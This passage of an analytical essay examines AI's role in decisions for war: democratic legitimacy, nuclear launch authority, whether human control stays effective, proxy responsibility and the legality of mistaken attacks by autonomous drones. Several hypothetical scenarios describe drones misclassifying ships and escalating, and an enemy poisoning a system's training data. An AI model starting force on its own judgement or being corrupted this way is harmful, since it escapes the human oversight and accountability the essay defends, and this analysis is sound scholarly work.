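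His example of Libya is even more telling, because a machine's forecast would have been right. When NATO intervened in 2011, nobody seriously doubted that it could defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Gaddafi fell, the country broke apart, and slave markets later appeared. The mistake was to ask how the fighting would end without thinking enough about what would follow.

These cases are good evidence that technocratic thinking can lead governments into bad wars, but weaker evidence about AI, since people made all the mistakes without it. Leaders did not reliably recognise the risks of war before AI, and it might even make them more cautious. A president whose generals all promise a quick victory could benefit from a program that estimates the chance at 35%, or that lists twenty interventions in which the victors lost control of the country afterwards.

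The effect probably depends on when leaders consult the machine. If they first decide what they want and what they would sacrifice for it, they can use a forecast to see whether the sacrifice would be too great. Leaders who start from the forecast may come to want whatever it makes look achievable. Erskine also warns that people who get used to accepting a machine's output may stop using and maintaining their own expertise. A leader who has followed good advice for ten years would then be less able to recognise bad advice. Nobody has yet studied heads of government over such a period, so this fear is reasonable but untested.

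### Peace without a settlement

Renic thinks a war's success should be measured against a just peace, which requires more than an end to the fighting. The same distinction matters for the optimisation thesis, because "peace" can mean either the absence of fighting or a political settlement that the parties accept. A machine that minimises the chance of war optimises only for the absence of fighting.

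In the bargaining example, a split that gives A 0.6 of the territory keeps the peace while A's chance of winning is 0.6. If that chance rises to 0.9, A will accept no less than 0.8, so B has to hand over at least another 0.2. A peace that depends on the odds of winning needs a new bargain whenever those odds change much, and each new bargain is another opportunity for bluffing and mistakes.

France and Germany have had both kinds of peace over Alsace. Germany took it from France in 1871, and for 43 years the two countries did not fight. But many French people never accepted the loss, and France took it back after the First World War. Since 1945 both countries have accepted that Alsace is French. When Germany reunified in 1990, it gained about 16 million people and became much larger than France, yet neither government had to reconsider who should own Strasbourg. A forecast of who would win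 a war over the city was irrelevant because neither country was considering one.

Optimisation could help with a settlement like the one between France and Germany by finding possible terms and checking that both sides kept them, but it could not accept the terms on anyone's behalf. Politicians in both countries spent years persuading their voters, many of whom had lost relatives in the wars, that the old enemy had become a partner.

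Avoiding war matters a great deal even when no settlement is in sight. An armistice stopped the Korean War in July 1953, but the two Koreas have never signed a peace treaty. They have kept large armies facing each other ever since, and deterrence has spared millions of people another war. AI systems that gave both sides better warning, or detected a misunderstanding on the border before anyone fired, could help the armistice last. But if the armistice became so secure that leaders felt no urgency to negotiate, the two Koreas might still have no treaty a century after the fighting stopped.

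## What makes a decision for war legitimate, and what a machine's part changes

French and German politicians had to persuade their voters before the peace over Alsace became secure. A government that goes to war asks far more of people who had no part in the decision. Some of them must kill or die, and the rest must pay for the war and live with its consequences. Whether the government has the right to ask this is a question of legitimacy that better forecasting cannot settle.

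### Belief and rightful authority

"Legitimate" has two common meanings. The sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if its subjects believe they ought to obey it. Political philosophers usually mean that a government has the right to decide, whatever its subjects think. A survey can measure legitimacy in Weber's sense, but showing that a government has the right to decide requires an argument.

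The Iraq war shows the difference between public support for a war and the right to start it. In March 2003 about seven in ten Americans thought invading was right, and by 2008 fewer than half did. But nothing that happened after the invasion could change whether the American government had the right to invade in 2003.

Writers on AI and war sometimes shift between legitimacy as public perception and legitimacy as rightful authority. In a brief in Erskine's collection, Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University suggests ways to "increase the perception of democratic legitimacy", which a government might also increase through good publicity. Her deeper worry, that AI could help authoritarian ideals influence decisions for war, is about rightful authority.

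A legitimate government can still make an illegitimate decision. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* draws this distinction by contrasting police algorithms with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target voters. The police algorithms concern how a state uses its power, while Cambridge Analytica concerns whether elections still give the winners grounds to hold power. The debate about machines and war is mostly about how governments use their power.

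### Four standards

A decision for war can meet or fail four standards:

- Authorisation: people with the right to decide made the decision, under rules that already applied.
- Accountability: those who decided must answer for it afterwards, and others can remove or punish them.
- Reasons that the public can test: the government says why it is fighting, and outsiders can check its facts and its argument.
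- Good results: as far as anyone could tell at the time, the decision protects people better than the alternatives would.

The demand that wars be properly authorised is old. *War and Constitutional Design* quotes the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who wrote in 1532 that a king should make war on the judgement of many wise and upright men, not on his own or that of a few. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria after a chemical attack on civilians. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and dropped the plan. He would have won if seven MPs had changed sides, so a confident forecast from a machine could have changed the result even though MPs would still have cast every vote.

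A war can meet one standard of legitimacy and fail another. Congress voted for the Iraq war in October 2002 and the Commons in March 2003, but the main public reason for it, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, turned out to be false. In 2016 a British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot found that the government had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. The inquiry held the government to account to some extent, but Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the war, had left office nine years earlier.

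The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, when decisions reflect what citizens want. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, when decisions effectively serve their common interests. Authorisation contributes to input legitimacy, and good results contribute to output legitimacy. Accountability and public reasons support both, because they give citizens more control and leaders a motive to decide well.

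In Scharpf's account, output legitimacy depends on institutions, such as elections and independent expert bodies, that keep officials working for the public and stop them abusing their power. Good results alone do not make a ruler legitimate. By this reasoning, even a machine with an excellent record would need people who could discover a fault and had the authority to switch it off.

Some theorists of democracy, such as van Buuren in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, judge political decisions by whether voters can control them, regardless of what the decisions achieve. Voters can exercise this control by electing representatives, organising in parties and unions, or taking part directly, for example in a referendum. By this standard, a machine that kept the peace for a century without anyone's consent would be useful but not democratic, and its defenders would have to justify it on other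 grounds.

### Consent from those who bear the costs

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a state should need its citizens' consent to go to war. Citizens would hesitate, because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and take on the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts, so he can start a war for trivial reasons. This argument is partly a prediction, and it has not held up well. Citizens have often cheered at the start of a war, and in rich democracies a professional army now does the fighting for most voters.

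Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gave another argument, which does not depend on how cautious citizens are. A farmer may use up the potatoes and chickens he has raised, but a ruler may not use up his citizens, because they share in making the law. They must therefore consent, through their representatives, to each particular declaration of war and not only to war in general.

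A machine could partly satisfy the argument about caution. It has nothing to lose in a war, but a leader protected by a bunker may not lose much either, and a program could count the citizens' losses more carefully than the leader does. A machine could not satisfy the argument about rights in the same way, because estimating how many citizens will die, even exactly, is not the same as getting their consent.

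If everyone who bears the burdens of a war should consent to it, the consent of voters at home is not enough. Fallout from a nuclear war would reach neutral countries, and van Buuren concludes that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people they could harm have no say. This principle needs some limit, since Ukraine's defence has killed many Russians who had no vote in Ukraine, and few people think Ukraine needed their consent. The principle is more persuasive for neutral countries, which have neither attacked anyone nor agreed to share the danger.

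### Dahl's guardians

In a 1953 essay, Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, called it a "plain statement of fact" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), and set out much of the book's argument in a lecture in Chile that year (Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*).

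Guardianship means rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. Plato proposed it in the *Republic*, and Dahl also finds it in Confucian thought and in Lenin's doctrine that the party should lead because it understands the laws of history. The case for it has four steps:

1. Some public decisions are too complex for ordinary citizens to make well.
2. A minority has the technical and moral knowledge to make them, or could acquire it.
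3. That minority would use its knowledge for the public good.
4. The minority should therefore decide.

Dahl disputed the claim that guardians would have superior moral knowledge, even on nuclear weapons. These seem to be the best case for guardians, since few subjects are as complicated and none has worse possible consequences. But the people who make nuclear policy have to decide whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether deterrence is permissible, when to use the weapons, what to target, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think the small circle that had made American nuclear policy was especially qualified to answer these questions, and he thought its specialised training might even have dulled its moral sense.

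Experts cannot settle the facts and leave the moral questions to others, because the two are closely connected. Whether a risk of nuclear war is acceptable depends on the odds, on how bad each outcome would be, and on whether one would rather pursue the best outcome or avoid the worst. The choice of targets also involves moral judgment, even when planners separate military targets from civilian ones. Dahl cites a 1962 West German wargame in which the players chose only military targets, yet 10 to 15 million people would have died.

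A machine could be a better guardian than any general in some ways, since it may know more about missiles and has no career to protect or relatives to enrich, which removes one old worry about guardians. Moral knowledge is still the difficulty. A machine's priorities come from the developers who train it and the officials who write its instructions, so these people become the guardians, and they do have careers and interests. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that companies selling AI to armed forces profit from the idea of a desperate race with China, which some of them promote.

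Dahl's argument allows for expert advice. In later work he suggested choosing about a thousand citizens at random to study a difficult issue with help from experts and report their conclusions. Such an assembly could not meet during a missile's 30-minute flight, but it could decide years earlier what a warning or planning system should count as a loss and how large to consider each one. However, an enemy could read its report and learn how much the country would concede.

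### The case against a large part for machines

Baggiarini and the political scientist Sarah Logan supply most of the material for an argument against letting machines shape decisions for war:

1. In a democracy, the public must be able to test the government's reasons for a war and hold it to account for them.
2. If a machine's output largely determines the decision, those reasons depend on how the machine produced it.
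3. Nobody can give the public an adequate account of how it did so.
4. The public therefore cannot test the reasons, and officials cannot properly answer for them.
5. A decision made in this way is not democratically legitimate.

Many people respond to the third premise by asking for more transparent algorithms. Baggiarini (2024) calls this misguided because she thinks algorithmic decision-making naturally conceals things through "in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation". A decision is fragmented when, for example, a company trains a model, an intelligence agency adds secret data, an analyst writes the question, and a minister reads a one-page summary. Citizens could not tell from the published code who had decided what. In her brief for Erskine's collection, Baggiarini asks for social and political transparency as well as technical transparency. This might mean publishing who consulted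 the system, what they asked it, and what they did with the answer.

The conference version of her argument, *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2024), warns of "technological authoritarianism" and describes democracy as needing "multiplicity and struggle". The Syria vote was an example of that struggle, and a single estimate that every official accepted would leave less room for it. But the paper presents these forms of concealment as already typical of American war-making. If so, AI would worsen an existing problem, and part of the remedy must lie outside the technology.

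Decisions for war rest on intelligence. In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Logan (2024) argues that language models worsen two weaknesses of intelligence analysis, information scarcity and epistemic scarcity. Agencies are short of information because their targets hide it, and with language models they are also short of information about their own tools. Private companies dominate the collection of training data and, Logan argues, have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies. An agency therefore cannot easily build its own model, or check whether the data behind one it buys are credible and free from outside interference.

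Epistemic scarcity concerns how much anyone could learn from the available material. Even an agency with all the training data would have mostly English text from the internet. Suppose an analyst asks a model whether officers at a remote North Korean base would obey an order to attack. Those officers do not discuss the matter online. The model might still piece together a fluent answer from foreign commentators' guesses, which could reach the cabinet as intelligence.

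Part of this argument is now out of date. According to Erskine and Miller, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed in late 2024 to supply their models for American defence and national security work, so companies do have reasons to cooperate. But a company can supply a model without disclosing all the data it was trained on. Agencies can also give a model secret documents, which makes it less dependent on the internet, although it will still interpret them using patterns it learned there.

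What may be a larger change, described in an article published by the CIA (2026), is that generative AI can suggest hypotheses and write up conclusions. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, and they still did the reasoning. A committee investigating a disastrous war could once ask an analyst why she had rejected a rival explanation, but if a program drafted her assessment, she may never have considered one.

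Logan has since proposed a way to preserve some accountability, which Erskine and Miller summarise. Governments usually produce documents when they deliberate about war, and investigators can use them later, as Chilcot did. AI may replace part of this record with outputs that nobody can reconstruct. Logan would borrow rules of evidence from international criminal law rather than rely on transparent algorithms. These rules can apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about what happened. For instance, a tribunal can infer what a commander knew from what was going on around him. This approach could help establish who should answer for a war, but it could not help anyone judge the reasons for it beforehand.

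The case against machines depends heavily on its second premise, which is true of fewer wars than it may seem. In October 1962 American analysts found Soviet missiles in photographs of Cuba, and the ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the photographs to the United Nations Security Council. If a program had found the missiles, the photographs would have been just as convincing, and nobody would have needed to know how the program worked. Human sources can also be opaque. The American claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. The argument therefore applies only to wars for which a machine's output is the main evidence.

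A machine that could explain itself would weaken the third premise, though a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* also points out that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so explaining a decision does not authorise it.

### Sole launch authority

A defender of machines can reply that nuclear states already fail these standards without AI. Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues against existing practice in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) and in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. She calls nuclear arms "out of ratio" weapons because very few people can use them to kill a vast number. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry adds that a conventional war also needs the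 cooperation of many thousands of soldiers, who can refuse to fight. But a president can order a nuclear attack alone, and only a few officers are needed to carry it out.

Van Buuren cites a 2010 study which found that the executive controls the decision to use nuclear weapons in every nuclear-armed state for which information is available. France requires two military officials to verify a launch order, and Israel requires two people to authorise a launch. Voters in a democracy approve spending on the weapons through their representatives, but this does not mean they consent to any particular use of them.

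Sole authority is usually defended on the grounds that a president may have only minutes to respond, but Van Buuren replies that this is true only of retaliation before the enemy's missiles land. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough for a legislature to vote. The history of the Constitution supports a similar distinction. In 1787 its framers gave Congress the power to "declare" war rather than "make" it so that the president could repel sudden attacks, which is a much better argument for letting a president retaliate alone than strike first.

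*Bomb Control*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, complains that Scarry gives little credit to American arms control efforts since 1946 and seems to make no use of Dahl's work. The complaint about arms control is reasonable, but those efforts have mostly limited which weapons a president commands rather than his power to order their use.

Democratic control of nuclear weapons therefore hardly exists, which weakens the objection that AI would spoil it. But this reply has little force for conventional wars, on which legislatures often vote. It also overlooks the officers who still have to carry out a nuclear order, any of whom might refuse. Scarry is troubled that nuclear weapons can be used with the cooperation of so few people, and an automated system would need even fewer.

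The lack of popular control over nuclear weapons can also be a reason for reform. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that starting a nuclear war is probably the most consequential decision a state can make, so it should not be exempt from popular rule. It cites the French nuclear tests in Polynesia as an example of what secrecy allows, in which officials who did not have to answer to the public exposed thousands of civilians to dangerous radiation. Members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed a law forbidding the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war.

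### Justification by results

A machine's defenders can also appeal to the lives it would save. Suppose a country's leaders would go to war in ten of its next hundred crises. If a machine made the decision, the country would go to war in five, including two in which the leaders would have avoided war. The machine would prevent seven wars and cause two. If all the wars were equally destructive, it would be very hard to argue from results that the leaders should keep the decision.

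The families of soldiers killed in the two extra wars could still ask why their relatives had to die. The fact that the system does better on average would not show that either war was necessary. Many people accept vaccines on statistical grounds, although a few patients suffer serious side effects. But regulators publish the evidence from vaccine trials, and most adults can refuse the injection, whereas a conscript usually cannot refuse to fight.

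The public would also need evidence that the machine was better than human leaders. Leaders who keep the peace in 90% of crises have about a 12% chance of keeping it in twenty crises in a row, so a machine that did so might be no better than they are. The machine would need a run of 29 before such leaders had less than a 5% chance of matching it. Few countries face that many serious crises in a generation, so for a long time citizens would have to judge the machine by the reasons for trusting it rather than by its results.

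### Three hard cases

The four standards lead to different judgments about different uses of machines. A president who alone orders the first use of nuclear weapons is included for comparison.

| Decision | Authorisation | Accountability | Reasons the public can test | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes an automatic-retaliation law after open debate | Strong for the policy, weak for the particular war | Good until the system fires, doubtful afterwards | Good for the policy, poor for the alarm that sets it off | Depends on how many attacks it deters and how often it fires by error |
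| A leader follows a recommendation that no one can explain | Met in form | Voters can remove the leader, but the record may not explain the decision | None, unless there is other evidence | Unknown |
| A system avoids war better than leaders but cannot give reasons | Met only if citizens chose the system and can withdraw it | Weak for each decision | None for each decision, though its record may be open to testing | Good for wars avoided, uncertain for what it conceded |
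| A president orders nuclear first use alone | Weak, since voters chose the president but nobody voted for the war | Weak | Possibly none before the attack | Unknown |

*Assessment of three hypothetical cases and one existing power.*

The automatic-retaliation law is better authorised than anything nuclear states do now, but it does not meet Kant's demand for consent to each particular war. It could also outlive the people who agreed to it. If parliament passed the law in 2030 and the system fired in 2045, nobody under 33 would have been old enough to vote in 2030. An expiry date would help. The British Parliament has to renew the legal basis of the armed forces every five years, a practice that grew out of seventeenth-century fear of a king with a standing army, and it could do the same for a launch system.

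Some critics would reject the law however often parliament renewed it. In a 1983 letter that Dahl discusses, the American Catholic bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities, even after an enemy had struck American ones. If they were right, even a democratically passed law could not authorise such an attack, because voters cannot give their government a right that they do not have.

When a leader receives an unexplained recommendation for war, a useful test is whether she could defend the war without it. Suppose a program estimates a 92% chance that a neighbour will attack within two days and advises her to bomb its airfields. If she also has photographs of loaded bombers and an intercepted order, she can show them to a parliamentary committee and make the ordinary case for self-defence. Without such evidence, she would be asking citizens to risk their lives on the basis of an estimate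 she does not understand.

Leaders have always acted on advisers' hunches, which can be just as hard to explain as a machine's advice. But a leader can cross-examine an adviser, and a committee can later call the adviser to give evidence. An adviser may also resign in protest if the leader misuses the advice.

The hardest case is a machine that keeps the peace without explaining its decisions. Juries show that a decision can be legitimate without stated reasons. In England and the United States, a jury normally gives no explanation for its verdict, even when the verdict sends someone to prison for life. People accept this partly because the jurors are ordinary citizens, the public can hear the evidence, and the defendant can appeal. They might also accept a peace-keeping machine if a legislature had adopted it, its evidence were public, and somebody could overrule it. But in a military crisis,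 much of the evidence is secret, and an appeal may come too late.

The need for a machine to explain its decisions also depends on what it is allowed to do. If it could only block wars that leaders wanted to start, an explanation would matter less, because the people who want to fight should have to explain why. Parliament would still need a way to overrule the machine in case it blocked a war of self-defence. An explanation would matter much more if the machine could make concessions, because the people of a border town it handed over to avoid a war would have as good a claim to one as any soldier.

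### What a government owes other states

Authorisation at home does not settle whether other states should regard a war as legitimate. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Congress and the House of Commons supported the Iraq war, but the Council had not explicitly approved it, and in 2004 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, called it illegal. *Crusade Against Norms that Prohibit the Use of Force* (Mihalache, 2026) argues that democracies have adopted practices and language similar to those of autocracies when they justify force, and that this weakens the rules against aggression.

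Erskine and Miller observe that other states expect a government to justify its wars, usually by citing international law. A government that relied on an opaque system might be unable to explain its decision, or even to understand it fully. If the system came from a foreign company, other states might also doubt that the decision was fully the government's own.

A machine's secret estimate may be even less acceptable to other states than to voters. Under the *Caroline* standard, a state may strike before an attack only if the need is "instant, overwhelming". The standard goes back to a dispute between Britain and the United States over the steamer *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. Suppose the leader in the earlier example publicly defends her attack with the 92% estimate. Her citizens might believe her because a parliamentary committee had examined the program, but her neighbours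 would have no such assurance. If they accepted her claim anyway, any aggressor could justify an attack by announcing a similar number. She could let neutral inspectors test the program, but they might learn what her spies know.

### States that are not democracies

If a legitimate war requires the consent of free voters, many states' wars already lack that consent, so giving a machine a part in the decision does not remove it. But the people of a dictatorship also bear the burdens of war, so Kant's argument that rulers may not use up their citizens applies to them just as strongly. Other states are also entitled to ask a dictatorship to give the same reasons for going to war that they would ask of a democracy.

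*Authoritarian International Law, the Use of Force, and Intervention* suggests that how likely an authoritarian state is to use force depends on its type, such as a monarchy, military junta or people's republic, and on the ideology its leaders use to justify their power. Most autocrats also have to answer to somebody. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office, and his handling of Cuba was among their complaints. A ruler who could start a war with a machine and a few loyal technicians would need fewer colleagues to cooperate, so automation could weaken the limited accountability such a state has.

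Ideology may affect how a regime presents a machine's advice. A party that claims to rule because it has a scientific understanding of history already claims to be a guardian in Dahl's sense, and it could offer the advice as further proof of its superior knowledge. A general who claims to embody the will of the nation might be more embarrassed to admit that software had advised him. Either might persuade the public, but the public's belief would not give the party or the general the right to send people to war.

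Democracies may also feel pressure to copy their rivals. Logan thinks authoritarian states have an operational advantage in building language models because they can get online data from private companies more easily. If a democracy responded by weakening its own legal protections, it might get better intelligence but lose some of the public control that made its decisions legitimate.

### What citizens and officers accept

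Polls on related subjects give some hints about whether people would regard a war as legitimate if AI had influenced the decision. In a 2020 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, about six in ten people opposed weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, but the question was about the battlefield, not the decision to go to war. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and MPs about a Russian launch system, so their experiments measured reactions to a rival's system rather than willingness to accept one at home.

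Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College came closer to the subject by surveying officers at the American army and navy war colleges about AI in strategic deliberations. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random, to show which features matter. In his brief for Erskine's collection, he reports that the officers generally trusted AI. Their trust depended on whether the use was non-lethal, how precise the system was and whether humans oversaw it. It also depended on how well the system protected civilians and soldiers and helped the mission, and on regulation, particularly international regulation.

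Officers who trust a system to work may still think it should have no part in a decision for war, and they are not typical citizens. Researchers could test public acceptance directly by describing the same crisis to everyone and randomly varying whether parliament had voted, whether an AI system had recommended war and whether the government could explain the recommendation. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between them.

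The researchers would need to ask separately whether respondents supported the war and whether the government had the right to decide in that way, because people easily forgive a procedure that gives them the result they want. They should also vary how the war ended, because voters who accept a machine's advice after a quick victory might not accept it after a long defeat.

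## Whether keeping a human in control preserves accountability

People on opposing sides of this debate tend to agree that a human should stay in control of a decision to go to war. That gives voters, courts and other states somebody to question afterwards. But a person can give the final approval and still have very little influence on the outcome. In that case, blaming them does little to prevent the next mistake.

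### Nominal and effective control

Human control is nominal when somebody has to approve a decision but could not realistically have decided otherwise. It is effective when that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one and act on the difference. Effective control has five conditions:

- Time to think, after subtracting the minutes it takes to reach the person and carry out the order.
- Independent information, from at least one source that the machine has not processed.
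- Competence, both in the subject and in how the machine tends to fail.
- Authority to refuse.
- Freedom from penalty for refusing.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes a similar list from the political theorist Elke Schwarz for weapons that a human supervises. Schwarz wants the operator to understand the target, the system and the setting, and to be able to intervene in time. She also wants the machine to be predictable, transparent, reliable and well tested. She doesn't mention penalties there, but they matter a great deal in a chain of command. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch American nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

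Drills could show whether human control is effective. If a machine recommends launching 100 times in a drill and is wrong 90 times, an officer who approves 80% of both correct and wrong recommendations stops 18 of the 90 mistakes. Somebody refusing 20% of the recommendations at random would be expected to stop as many. An officer with a second source of information might approve nine of the ten correct recommendations and only nine of the 90 wrong ones. The gap between an officer's approval rates for correct and wrong recommendations is a rough measure of how much his judgement adds. It is 80 percentage points for the second officer and zero for the first.

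### Six minutes and one assessment

A phone call wakes a president. A hypersonic missile may hit her command bunkers in six minutes, the shortest warning time that Lowther and McGiffin consider. A program has combined the satellite and radar data and estimated a 94% probability of an attack.

If it takes one minute to connect the call and confirm who is on it, 90 seconds to brief her and another 90 seconds to send an order, she has two minutes to think. She has no independent information. The general on the line believes the attack is real, but he has read the same assessment, so his agreement is not further evidence. She is not competent to judge the program's 94% figure either. She had one briefing on the program a year ago, and nobody can tell her how often a 94% assessment has been right, because the program has never been running during a real attack.

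The president has full authority to refuse, and no court would punish her for it. But she knows that if the attack is real, people will remember her as the president who ignored the warning. Her advisers risk their careers if they urge her to wait and turn out to be wrong.

If a president approves a launch because of a false alarm, the record will show that a human decided, and she will take the blame for an error she had almost no chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

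She is still partly responsible. She and her predecessors chose to rely on missiles that might have to launch within minutes and to buy one program without a separate check on it, and they had years to decide. A legislature can question them about these choices before anything goes wrong, which is more useful than an inquiry after a nuclear war.

The best remedy is to make the two-minute decision unnecessary. She can wait if enough of her forces would survive an attack and someone could still give them orders. Waiting gives her time and independent evidence, because she will see whether the missile arrives. A second sensor would give her evidence but no extra time, and better training would give her neither.

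### Misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility

A leader with weeks to decide can also give up control without noticing. Erskine describes two ways in which AI that only advises could weaken the rules that restrain states from going to war.

She calls one of them the risk of misplaced responsibility, the comforting illusion that the machine can take over as the responsible agent. For example, when a cabinet is considering whether to bomb a neighbour's missile factory, a minister who would normally ask how many families live beside it might not ask, because the program has already rated the expected harm as proportionate. If the other ministers do the same, they will all have voted without any of them judging whether the harm is proportionate.

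The other risk is predicted permissibility, in which a machine reduces a complicated question about the right to use force to a single answer that looks more certain than it is. If a program estimates an 85% chance that a neighbour will attack within a month, ministers may conclude that self-defence allows them to strike first. But the figure does not show whether talks could still prevent the attack, or how much harm a strike would do.

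Between 2019 and 2021, an American special forces unit tested Raven Sentry, a program that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with about 70% accuracy. That is useful for deciding which outpost to reinforce. But if a government attacked every neighbour that a program identified as planning a war, and the program was right 70% of the time, three in ten of the wars the government called defensive would be against states that were not planning one.

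Erskine's argument is conceptual. Governments were also overconfident about intelligence long before AI, as Britain's was about Iraq in 2003. A program that gave a range of 40% to 85% and listed the unknowns might make a cabinet more careful than a confident general would.

She proposes teaching leaders that the outputs are "data-driven guesses", stating explicitly that leaders remain responsible, and designing the systems so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents. She also wants new international norms on whether and when states may consult such systems about starting a war. These steps take little effort and are worth taking. A minister with a week to decide will probably read the evidence more closely if she knows she must defend the decision herself, but the same reminder would do little for a president with two minutes.

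### Proxy responsibility

Telling leaders that they are responsible doesn't help much if no single person made the mistake. Programmers, suppliers, analysts and officials may each have contributed a little to a bad recommendation. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference paper by Mitja Sienknecht, calls it ethically unacceptable for lethal violence to be possible when nobody can be blamed for wrongdoing.

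In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes filling the gap by having somebody take responsibility for the decisions of a machine that cannot bear it. An AI oversight body within the government's decision-making on war would make it possible to assign this responsibility to individuals. For example, five named officials might test a warning program, sign a statement that it is fit for use, and answer to parliament if it fails.

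Ministers already sometimes answer for failures without being found personally to blame. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, because he accepted that somebody should answer for his department's failure to foresee it. An official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion.

Carrington, however, had run the department. If the five officials could only advise, they would be accepting blame for something they could not stop. Proxy responsibility is fair only if they can withhold approval from a program, see its records and switch it off. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, in another brief in Erskine's collection, suggest that states consider an independent regulator for AI that supports decisions on the use of force, with the regulation of nuclear technology as a possible model. Nuclear regulators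 can shut down a power station, and a regulator for this kind of AI would need similar authority.

Although the body could do nothing during the president's six minutes, it could refuse beforehand to approve a system that gives her a single unverifiable number. But its approval might also give her a new excuse, that she followed a certified program. To avoid worsening the risk of misplaced responsibility, the law would have to make the officials answerable for the program and the president for the war.

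### Experts in the loop

The sociologist Jenny Davis is more concerned with who works with the AI. In her brief for Erskine's collection, she rejects full automation and would prohibit automated decisions to use force. She also rejects a system run by people with mainly technical skills, whom she calls "technicians-in-the-loop". She wants senior officers and intelligence specialists to be core decision-makers, with enough technical training to understand the AI's output.

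Her proposal directly improves competence. When the Thule radar reported a missile attack in 1960, it was useful to ask where Khrushchev was, but a technician might have checked only the radar. Experts may also have independent information, such as a diplomat's knowledge of what an adversary said the week before.

Experts can still be wrong. The crew of the *Vincennes* were trained, and their combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but they took it for a fighter descending towards them. The proposal also doesn't give anyone more time, and its rules would have to protect experts who disagree, because an expert who expects to lose his post for contradicting the program may keep quiet. A government could make it the job of one person in the room to argue against every recommendation.

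### Delegating the start of a war

Some governments may decide that no human, expert or not, could respond quickly enough to hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks, and that they need autonomous systems to do it. Ashley Deeks discusses this possibility in *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024). If such a system can start the fighting, the state that owns it may in effect have delegated the decision to go to war. Deeks advises states to check whether their domestic law allows this, and treats whether a leader should do it as a separate question.

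The answer will vary from country to country. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, normally in advance. If parliament approved a patrol by armed drones and the drones sank another state's ship by mistake, members of parliament could fairly object that they had not agreed to a war.

Leaders have delegated before, as American presidents did to some commanders during the Cold War. But unlike a program, which can do only what its designers prepared it to do, a commander can notice that a situation is not the one the president had in mind, and can be tried by a court martial afterwards. Delegating to a machine therefore returns most of the accountability to whoever approved the delegation, on terms fixed months or years before the crisis.

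### When a mistaken attack is unlawful

A state may also have to answer to the country it attacked. Lawyers disagree about how the UN Charter's ban on force applies to a state that defends itself against an attack that does not exist. In one of Deeks's scenarios, two warships from State B are passing lawfully when State A's armed underwater drones misclassify their passage as an imminent attack and sink them.

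The disagreement is partly about intention. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* reports that most commentators think a state breaks the prohibition only if it meant to use force against the victim, but rejects this view and argues from state practice that responsibility is objective. Deeks takes a middle position in her brief for Erskine's collection. She thinks a mistaken attack is probably unlawful unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or another recognised excuse applies.

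| Legal test | Result for the drones that sank two warships |
|---|---|
| State A must have intended to use force against State B | Probably lawful, since A intended no attack on B |
| An honest and reasonable mistake excuses State A | Depends on how carefully A built, tested and protected the drones |
| Causing the harm is enough | Unlawful, however careful A was |

*The three tests applied to Deeks's scenario.*

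Deeks argues that a reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and ensure it used no more force than necessary. The state would also test the system against attacks by friendly hackers and against other autonomous systems. If states thought these extra checks went beyond what is reasonable, she thinks they should adopt a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", for machines that can start a war. State A would have to prove that it had taken care, and she doubts that the drones in this scenario would meet the stricter standard.

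In another scenario, an enemy secretly corrupts the training data of State A's drones, and the drones fire on an uninvolved country's cruise ship. State A might plead *force majeure*, an event beyond its control. But a state can't use this excuse if it took on the risk, and a government that sends armed drones to sea should expect somebody to tamper with them.

Deeks also imagines drone fleets from two states, A and B, that meet by chance. A's drones use sonar to inspect B's, which jam the signal. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's fire missiles back. Each step looks defensive to the side that takes it. Deeks thinks both states acted unreasonably, because by now anyone deploying such drones should expect them to meet others.

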